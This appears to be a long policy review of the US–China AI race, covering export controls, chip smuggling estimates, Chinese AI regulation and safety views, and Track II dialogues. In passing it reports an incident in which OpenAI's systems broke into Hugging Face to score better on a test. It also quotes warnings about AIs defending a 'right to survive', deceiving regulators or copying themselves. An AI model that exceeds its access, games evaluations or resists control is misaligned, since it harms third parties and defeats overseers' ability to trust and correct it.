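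A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. This supports the second premise, but it also implies that large cuts in China's compute would add fairly little time to the lead, unless they also stopped Chinese companies from running their models for customers and earning the money to train new ones. If a rule took away a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for frontier work, for example, the ratio would go from 16 to 24, which would add about two months.

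The estimate's weakness is that the Institute can observe the 6.5 months but has to infer the 13. The difference could come from distillation, clever engineering, chips the Institute failed to count, or a mistake in how it relates compute to capability. The Institute checked its estimate against the few published experiments on distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that distillation could improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had made genuine innovations. ChinaTalk agrees that these laboratories have innovated, but argues that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and should find more such improvements.

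In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and people widely repeated its claim to have trained it for about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Critics took the model and its reported cost as proof that American export controls had failed or that compute mattered less than people thought.

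Heim defended the controls by arguing that they were too recent to judge. DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s before the controls began, and may have bought H800s during the year when that was legal. Heim expected the controls to matter more once training took far more chips and many people were using the models, because they affect how many chips a country can obtain over the long term. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, went further and argued that DeepSeek's results made controls more important. He reasoned that companies usually spend the savings from cheaper training on a better model, so efficient engineers are more dangerous competitors when they have more chips.

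Heim's answer was reasonable in early 2025, but it became weaker with each year that the gap stayed about the same size, and by late 2026 the controls were four years old. Still, the stable gap can't show that chips don't matter, because Chinese developers were still getting them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's progress to talent, loopholes and distillation. That is possible, but with loopholes this large, even the controls' defenders have not yet seen them in full effect.

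A company's compute also depends on its budget. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Some of that gap would remain even if Chinese companies could buy any chip they could afford. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, finds little in China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data that could change who leads at the frontier. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that can't make up for missing chips. Laboratories in both countries also train their models mostly on the same internet data.

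The next year may provide a better test of whether distillation or chips matter more. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin reports that Chan told VOA the reduction would first affect updates to existing models, while the rule on renting would affect the large training runs behind flagship releases. If updates slow down first and flagships later, researchers might be able to separate the two effects, though evasion of both sets of measures could prevent this.

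### What still reaches China

Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird found in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023) that smuggling was happening on a limited scale and could become more serious. They recommended, among other measures, a registry of who owned each chip. By 2025 the evidence of large operations was stronger. Gregory Allen told a House committee that year about eight smuggling networks that journalists had interviewed in 2024, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. In a June 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

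Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and investigative reporting to establish a lower estimate of smuggled chips, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and then allows for undetected smuggling. The Institute for Progress, as reported by the Hindustan Times, and ChinaTalk have each estimated rented chips for late 2026.

| Source | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
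| CNAS, 2025 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Compute smuggled through 2025, in H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% confidence); median 660,000, about a third of China's total |
| Institute for Progress, late 2026 | Shares of China's current compute | Rented: nearly a quarter; smuggled: a further fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Rented compute | About a fifth of China's total; a third of what it can use for frontier training, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents |

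The estimates in the table don't form a trend because they measure different things. One covers chips that entered in a single year, while others cover everything available at a given date. The total is also uncertain. The Russian trade publication ServerNews, reporting on the Institute's work in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, says China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, while ChinaTalk's figures for November imply closer to six million.

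An earlier estimate of the total shows how much such numbers depend on assumptions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and rentals, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article with the same title, based on a colleague's separate work, reached the same figure by estimating how much compute China's chatbots, businesses and training runs need. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second method found a need for about 558,000 H100-equivalents and then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any time. The companion article gives 10 to 30 per cent as the plausible range, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

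Official records confirm how restricted chips reach China, but not how many do. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data and found chips arriving through universities, neighbouring countries and companies with obscure owners. The universities bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million over about half a year, according to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The search found only records that name the chip, and a careful smuggler would omit the name. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a much higher figure in *No Red Flags*, where they claim that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China.

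These estimates suggest that better enforcement would deny China a good deal of compute. ChinaTalk calculates that each 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the new rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six months in its title therefore correspond to stopping roughly half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the gap in model capability to be narrower than the delay in compute.

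Companies have already reported some effects. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Sources told Reuters that Zhipu's next model was late and might slip to 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Companies may be blaming the controls for some delays that had other causes. Large companies can also use their stocks of Nvidia chips, which DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu mostly lack.

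### Self-sufficiency and hostility

Huang and other critics argue that tighter controls will make China self-reliant sooner, and that the United States should keep it dependent instead. Some evidence supports the first claim. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Analysts quoted by the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, expect a prolonged halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips.

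However, a high share of the Chinese market doesn't mean that domestic companies produce much compute, because they would have the whole market if imports stopped, even if they made very little. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who defends the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese company CXMT makes is usable, and China's leading chip foundry has trouble getting the best equipment. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025) that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but still faced major bottlenecks. Several of these problems result from the equipment controls that Khan and Flynn had proposed, so the critics' argument is stronger against controls on chips than against controls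 on chipmaking equipment.

It is also unclear whether selling chips would keep China dependent. Beijing had made self-sufficiency a national goal well before 2022, and it has in effect blocked H200 imports so that companies will buy domestic chips. But the controls also give those companies a reason to buy domestic chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes their choice between making quick progress with the chips they have and investing in resistance to sanctions. Investing in resistance makes more sense the more certain they are that American supply will end.

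*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two American policies and two rates of Chinese chip production.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sales and rentals, through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
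| Strict controls and enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a larger gap for any given rate of Chinese production. But if strict controls caused that production to grow quickly, and sales would have kept it slow, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Critics could then say that the United States had gained a few years but created a stronger competitor. Defenders who expect very powerful AI before 2030 would gladly accept that outcome. Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting leadership, so the United States should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own innovation.

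The hostility that the controls cause is harder to estimate. In autumn 2025, after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. The two governments suspended both measures after Trump and Xi met. In November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it firmly opposed the rule on renting. Trump and Xi still held their summit in Shenzhen days later, which is modest evidence that a new control needn't end talks.

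The summit is poor evidence about enmity as the race models define it, because governments can meet cordially while both grow more afraid of losing. A Chinese leader who reads that the United States wants the largest possible lead in AI might reasonably conclude that it plans to use that lead against China. Defenders can reply that Beijing reached this conclusion long ago, in which case further controls would widen the gap and add little enmity. The third premise depends on which view is closer to the truth, and nobody has a way to measure that.

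### Whether the leader would slow down

In the 2013 race model, the leader can use its whole lead for safety because nobody else is close enough to overtake it. But each leading American company's nearest competitor is another American company. Doubling the country's lead over China would give OpenAI no more time before Anthropic or Google caught up. The national lead could allow a slowdown only if the companies agreed on one or the government imposed it.

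Company leaders have begun to talk in these terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covers the aftermath of an incident in which OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to score better on a test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the industry might have to pace development while society prepared for new capabilities. The pause shows that one company can stop after an accident, but not that companies would stop together before one, or that they would use a longer lead for testing rather than to sell more products.

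The White House has treated the narrow lead as a reason not to use any of it for safety work. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Most measurements show a lead of about that size. Amodei, by contrast, thinks such a lead leaves a limited amount of time for safety work.

Both assume that if the United States slows down, China continues at the same speed. ChinaTalk disputes this because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. In an invented example, the United States is seven months ahead and halves its pace for a year, making six months of progress. If China makes a full 12 months of progress, the lead shrinks to one month. But if half of China's progress comes from following the United States, that half also halves, so China makes nine months of progress and the lead shrinks to four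 months.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown in more detail. Limiting the compute or automation that laboratories may use for research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. If laboratories instead held back finished models for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait six more months to learn from them, and the gap might barely change. But these delays wouldn't slow research inside the laboratories, so they would do little about dangers that arise before release. The argument also weakens as the controls succeed. If China were cut off from distillation and American chips, it would be further behind, but any progress it still made would be independent of American laboratories, so an American slowdown wouldn't slow it.

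tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore want researchers to estimate what the gap would become if the United States slowed down, and to separate China's own capabilities from those it gets from America. That would be more useful to somebody planning a slowdown than another measurement of the current gap.

### How far ahead is far enough

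On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked them how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from their policies that they want the largest lead they can get, which was Sullivan's goal in 2022 and is now Amodei's. If no lead is ever large enough, the fourth premise fails, because the United States would never use its lead to slow down. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

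She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. When measurements show that China is behind at the frontier, people point to its electricity, engineers or factories. Some of these concerns are better supported than she allows. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a congressional commission on relations with China, argues that Chinese manufacturers generate valuable data when they use AI in factories, and that chip controls do little about this. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues almost the reverse, that the number of AI "workers" a country can run depends on its compute, and that the United States then had about ten times as much as China. Both reports are about economic and military strength over many years, and have little bearing on whether American laboratories could take an extra six months to test a model.

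A proponent of controls could answer Qian by starting with the length of the slowdown needed. If the tests and security work before a dangerous model took nine months, for example, and an American slowdown of that length would shorten the lead by five months, then a lead of somewhat more than five months would be enough. By most measurements, the United States already has one. The people Qian spoke to had not decided how many months safety work would need, so they could not tell whether the existing lead was long enough.

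## China as a regulator: the study of Chinese AI rules and safety views

An American slowdown in AI development would be less risky if the Chinese government also wanted to keep dangerous AI under control. Models of an AI race can't show whether it does, because modelers have to assume each side's preferences, and counts of smuggled chips show only what Chinese companies want to buy. In 2018 Dafoe called China poorly understood, and since then a small group of researchers who read Chinese has tried to change that. They first studied how strong China was in AI, then who writes its rules and what its officials fear.

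### Measuring China in 2018

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) came out eight months after the Chinese government's national AI plan. Ding, then a researcher at GovAI, thought four common beliefs about Chinese AI were myths: that the planning started with the national plan, that orders from the top explained everything, that China was winning an arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed ethics or safety.

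He built an AI Potential Index to test the claim about winning. He split AI capability into four drivers and found figures for each country's share of the world total. He averaged the figures within each driver, then averaged the four results with equal weight.

| Driver | Figures used | China's share (%) | US share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
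| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment in 2012–16; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

Ding scored China at about half the American total, with a lead only in data. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, thought data would outweigh everything else. Ding calculated that China would draw level only if data mattered more than four times as much as each other driver. On his figures, if data counts w times as much as each other driver, China's total is 48.5 + 20w and the American total is 124.6 + 5.5w, which are equal when w is 76.1/14.5, or about 5.2.

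Ding presented the index as a first attempt, and its inputs were rough. The number of phone users, for example, is a crude proxy for training data. China also received 48 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, but only 6.6 per cent of AI investment from 2012 to 2016. If Ding had used the 2017 funding alone to score companies, China would have scored 23 and the United States 32, a much smaller gap than the index showed.

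His other findings had more influence on later research. Ministries, cities and companies were pursuing their own interests under the national plan, and some had started before it. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. The plan also set a timetable for regulation, with initial laws and ethical norms by 2025 and a fuller system by 2030.

Ding found little contact between China and the West on AI safety. Of more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, one worked at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong. But these numbers measure participation in Western initiatives, so they leave out people who voiced their concerns only in Chinese. Ding found people with such concerns by reading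 Chinese sources. A 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and scholars from a state think tank called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school argued against excessive worry, while the head of a communications law institute wanted scholars to deal with the problems in advance.

### Translation and its readers

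Ding went on to write ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese articles and reports on AI. He discusses why in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast about the unequal flow of information between China and the West. Chinese academics, companies and even state media follow foreign debates closely. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), for example, describes how they studied New York City's proposals on algorithmic transparency before China wrote its own rules.

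Laws and plans also had to be translated. In 2018 Ding referred readers to a full English translation of the national AI plan from New America, the think tank where a group of China specialists had started the DigiChina project. DigiChina later moved to Stanford University and became a standard source for Chinese technology law. By 2023, translations and commentary often appeared within days of a new policy document. Ten years earlier, hardly anyone outside China had examined such documents.

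In 2018 the subject was an optional subsection of Zwetsloot's syllabus, but it soon had its own reading lists. The *China x AI Reference List*, updated in 2025, grew out of a six-week discussion group and draws on several earlier lists that were only about China.

The choice of which Chinese documents to translate creates a bias. Subscribers to ChinAI vote on what Ding should translate, and they voted overwhelmingly for ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank behind the 2017 book. Foreigners who care about safety will tend to choose Chinese documents about safety, and may conclude that officials in Beijing read mostly about safety too.

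### How one rule came about

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment works backwards from the finished rules to describe a "policy funnel" with four layers. Real-world events create a problem. The views of Xi and the Communist Party determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and ministries write the rule. Proposals can move back and forth between layers.

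The 2023 measures on generative AI, which produces text or images, are an example of this process. On 25 November 2022, regulators finalised a rule on "deep synthesis", their term for content that AI creates or alters. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rule technically covered most uses of chatbots, but officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, found it inadequate. They had written it with faked videos in mind, and labels are less useful for text than for faked videos. The rule also applied only to services provided over the internet.

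Xi said in 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", which gave officials a direction but few details. Sheehan found no sign that Xi intervened in the AI rules. State media often credit him with directing policy in other areas but did not do so for these rules, and the texts lacked the uncompromising style of policies he has managed personally.

In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule that covered almost the same applications as the deep synthesis rule. It would have required providers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and to ensure that chatbot output was "true and accurate". Nobody knew how to build such a chatbot, since language models regularly produce false statements. Chinese companies and scholars objected, and a public debate followed about how to control content without stifling a young industry.

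The CAC and six other agencies issued the final version on 10 July, after three months, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls unusually quick. The new signatories included the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on generative AI services* explains that the regulators responded to the criticism by dropping the requirement that output be true and accurate. Providers instead had to take effective steps to make it more accurate. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* notes another concession, an exemption for organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public in China.

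The CAC, a leading regulator, published a strict draft and had to retreat, which counts against the idea that Chinese AI rules arrive complete from the top. It is unclear from this history who made the CAC retreat. Companies may have persuaded it, or senior leaders may have decided that growth mattered more, and the planning ministry's signature fits both explanations. Sheehan's funnel doesn't help decide between them, because it allows ideas to travel in any direction and so fits almost any history. It is more useful as a guide to where early signs of a new rule might appear.

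### What the rules require

Three binding rules form the core of the system. The table gives the main duties, using the final text for generative AI.

| Rule and date in force | Control of content | Protection of people | Duties to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Spread "positive energy"; let staff adjust lists of popular topics | Users can switch recommendations off and ask for explanations; fair pay and rest for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets; no unreasonable price discrimination | File algorithms that could sway public opinion, with a security self-assessment |
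| Deep synthesis, January 2023 | No fake news; review of prompts and outputs | Watermarks, plus visible labels on content that could mislead; reminders to get a person's consent before altering their face or voice | File algorithms; assess security where content may affect national security |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | Uphold "core socialist values" | Respect intellectual property; prevent discrimination; improve accuracy | Assess security and file algorithms for services that could sway public opinion |

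The rule on recommendation algorithms never uses the term "artificial intelligence". It began in 2017, when the Party became alarmed about Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm rather than an editor to choose what people read. Other groups then added their concerns. The protections for workers followed a 2020 magazine article about delivery riders whose apps pushed them into danger. Tencent persuaded officials to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes", which sounded sinister.

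All three rules use a registry in which developers describe their algorithms and training data, and the government publishes a shortened version of each entry. Some companies have had to file more than five times for one app. When CAC officials first met companies about their filings, the officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies used metaphors to explain it. Sheehan thinks the registry will still be useful, because regulators can reuse it in each new rule and learn as they go.

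After 2023, regulators wrote more standards and fewer binding rules. China's cabinet had announced in 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law, but the legislative plans for 2025 did not make one a priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law later in 2025 added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Experts had written the drafts of an AI law that were in circulation in October 2026.

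China's main new rule of 2026 covers chatbots that imitate people. It took effect in July and bans companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a familiar pattern in which the drafters removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale, though this time they also strengthened protections for children.

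### Counting Chinese safety work

Concordia AI has tried to measure Chinese interest in AI safety in a series of reports covering technical research, domestic policy, China's positions abroad, the views of experts and the public, and what companies do. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorts policy documents by legal force, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. A simple count would give a voluntary standard the same weight as a rule that can close a service.

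Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous half-year, and attributed a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. Topics included making a model forget dangerous knowledge and testing whether models seek power. Concordia AI's Brian Tse wrote in *Time* in August 2025 that the number of such papers had more than doubled in a year. He also wrote that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

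More Chinese companies also made commitments. In May 2024, Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. That December, the signatories of a Chinese pledge included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and a ByteDance subsidiary.

These counts of activity need a baseline, because AI research of every kind was expanding in China, and papers on safety could double without taking up a larger share of researchers' time. Concordia AI also works to bring Chinese and foreign safety experts together, so it has some interest in finding that China has such experts. Its tests of models give a less favorable picture. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

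### Comparing what experts said

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared the two countries more directly by collecting public statements from both. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to choose further keywords, such as the terms for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized statements by officials and by academics at institutions that regularly advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

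Research on Chinese views of AI safety found strong warnings. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University compared AI to nuclear technology. Fang Binxing, known as the architect of China's internet censorship system, warned that AI systems that came to defend a "right to survive" could fight humans.

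Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were almost certain to conclude that experts in both countries acknowledge them. They call their method subjective and don't claim that the quotations are typical. The collection does show that prominent Chinese scientists can acknowledge such risks in public, which some Americans doubted.

The sources also differ between the two halves. Three of the five American quotations on safety come from members of Congress. Four of the seven Chinese quotations come from scientists, and the other three come from a single technical standard, with two of them about political content. On this evidence, Chinese scientists were as worried as American ones in 2024, but the Chinese state had said much less about safety.

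Wasil and Durgin noted that China had not announced a safety institute like those in Britain and the United States. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to those institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the launch as an important sign of how the Chinese debate is changing, but notes that there was little public reporting about the association. Its Chinese name translates as a research network for AI "development and safety", with development first. The British institute, by contrast, is part of the government. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, conclude that the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

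### Does regulating AI mean fearing it?

China's strict regulation of AI does not necessarily mean that it shares the concern about catastrophe, though people who favour cooperation sometimes argue that it must. Part of the confusion comes from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of chatbots that criticise the Party, fraud, or machines that escape human control.

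Control of content, the first of these, runs through all three rules, and Sheehan considers it their overriding goal. A 2024 standard from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, requires providers to monitor what users type and suspend anyone who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Its list of security risks includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

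China's concern about harm from ordinary products is also well documented. Its rules protect delivery riders, children and people whose faces appear in faked videos, and these protections do not serve censorship. The concern has spread to criminal misuse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank tested AI coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments.

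Official concern about loss of control is newer and mostly appears in documents without legal force. The 2024 standard includes a sentence saying that providers should be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from the same year, lists the danger that AI could become uncontrollable. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, introduced five levels of risk, up to "extremely serious", based on a system's use, intelligence and scale (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the CAC guided the project and that the framework, though not binding, could foreshadow standards or regulations.

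Official attention increased again in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, and covered version 3.0 of the framework two weeks later. But the think tank that tested coding models, while acknowledging that AI might escape control, ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. According to American Affairs, Americans widely see the AI race as a sprint to AGI, while senior people in China think about the technology's potential quite differently. That may explain the ranking, since people who don't expect AGI soon have little reason to treat its dangers as urgent.

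The 2023 rule is clearer evidence of what worried the Chinese government. It exempts organisations that keep their systems from the public, which fits a government worried mainly about what citizens read. A government that feared losing control of AI would also want to know what happens inside laboratories, since a model could deceive its developers or copy itself before release. The exemption is understandable as help for industry, but it leaves out the stage of development where this danger begins. The rule is therefore evidence of concern about content and products, but almost no evidence of concern about catastrophe.

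China already has a registry, testing organisations, officials who examine models, and the power to block a service. If its leaders came to fear losing control of AI, they could redirect these tools faster than a country starting from nothing could build them. But registration records would help little with a secret military project, and officials who learned their job by checking models' political answers would need new skills.

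### Whether the scientists speak for the state

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, warns of an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. It singles out Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Its main example is the company pledge of December 2024, which used the ambiguous word *anquan*. It also disputes Sheehan's view that official use of the word has begun to include international worries about existential risk.

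Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* questions how much influence scholars have. Academics were still debating AI governance intensely in 2025, but their discussions seemed to have limited effect on policy, and the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules. Two years earlier, Sheehan had described a more open process in which scholars supplied provisions that became law. He may have described an unusually open period, when the problems were new and ministries had not yet formed fixed interests. He also acknowledged that few Chinese participants will contradict the Party's ideology. A scientist's public warning therefore shows that the Party tolerates the opinion, but not that the Party shares it.

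China's AI scientists have become harder to separate from the state. In 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, so Zhou now helps write national standards as well as warning about AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, his deputies include people from the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", but the priorities TC260 published days later were mostly about products: agents, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people.

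The Chinese government has also made its own statements about AI risk. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions possible problems with controlling frontier AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that one of the country's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. These statements carry more authority than a professor's, but they were addressed at least partly to foreigners, and a government that is behind in a race has reasons besides safety to ask for restraint.

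Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for what Beijing allows its companies to release. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Some companies have become more careful. Concordia AI reported in its newsletter a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks in October. China introduced export controls on AI that month, but Concordia AI wrote that the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

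## Dialogue between American and Chinese experts

Published rules and speeches leave it unclear what Chinese officials fear from AI. Since about 2019, American researchers have used unofficial meetings to ask Chinese experts who talk to those officials. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the subject at GovAI, wrote in ChinaTalk shortly before the September 2026 summit that Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. The organisers of these dialogues hope to give governments better information and ideas they can use. Official US–China talks on AI have been rare enough that one can check each for signs that the dialogues influenced it.

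### How a Track II meeting works

Usually two institutions, one from each country, convene the meeting together, and each invites people from its own side. Retired officials are useful because they know what a ministry might accept, and often know the people who now work there.

Participants normally agree that they may use what they hear but may not say who said it. Some groups publish a joint statement, while others only brief their own governments. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings Institution podcast, R. David Edelman says that governments keep "total deniability" about the results (Hass and Edelman, 2026). An official can wait to see how the other country's experts react to an idea and disown it if they react badly.

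Ideas from a dialogue can reach officials through a private briefing, a published paper or a participant who later takes a government job. Edelman, who has worked in government, says officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to do that work. He compares Track II talks to a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity he took part in, whose conclusions governments could adopt or ignore. The comparison slightly overstates Track II's influence, because governments choose the UN group's members and so have some reason to read what it writes.

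Officials also use unofficial meetings to send messages. On 12 November 2026, American party figures, strategists and business people met Chinese counterparts in Beijing for a regular dialogue between the two countries' political parties. The next day China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, received the Americans and called for more cooperation on AI, as VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports. He also objected to treating too many subjects as security questions, which American officials could easily read as a complaint about export controls. The dialogue was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II because the Chinese side included people from government departments.

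### Two long-running dialogues

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for about seven years. It focuses mainly on the risk that AI could draw the two countries into a war neither wants. Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, described their work at a UN conference in Geneva in summer 2026. Edelman said the dialogue was based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that both sides worried about terrorists and criminals using AI to make biological weapons or hack.

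Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than the Chinese government could follow. Americans often say this about their own government, but such an admission is unlikely to appear in a Chinese policy document. Learning things like this makes such meetings useful even if they never produce an agreement.

Ryan Hass, who also takes part, says progress has been jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the talks suddenly become more productive. He may be right, but a participant could then describe any number of fruitless meetings as preparation for the next good one. Both men have spent years on the dialogue, so their view of its value needs support from someone outside it.

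The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, bring together scientists rather than security specialists. Leading participants have included Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua, so the series extends beyond Americans and Chinese. The scientists publish a statement after each meeting, unlike the Brookings group, which talks mostly in private.

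| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on the risks of AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between states to prepare for emergencies, including ways to report incidents |
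| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers before they deploy a system, and red lines that others can verify |

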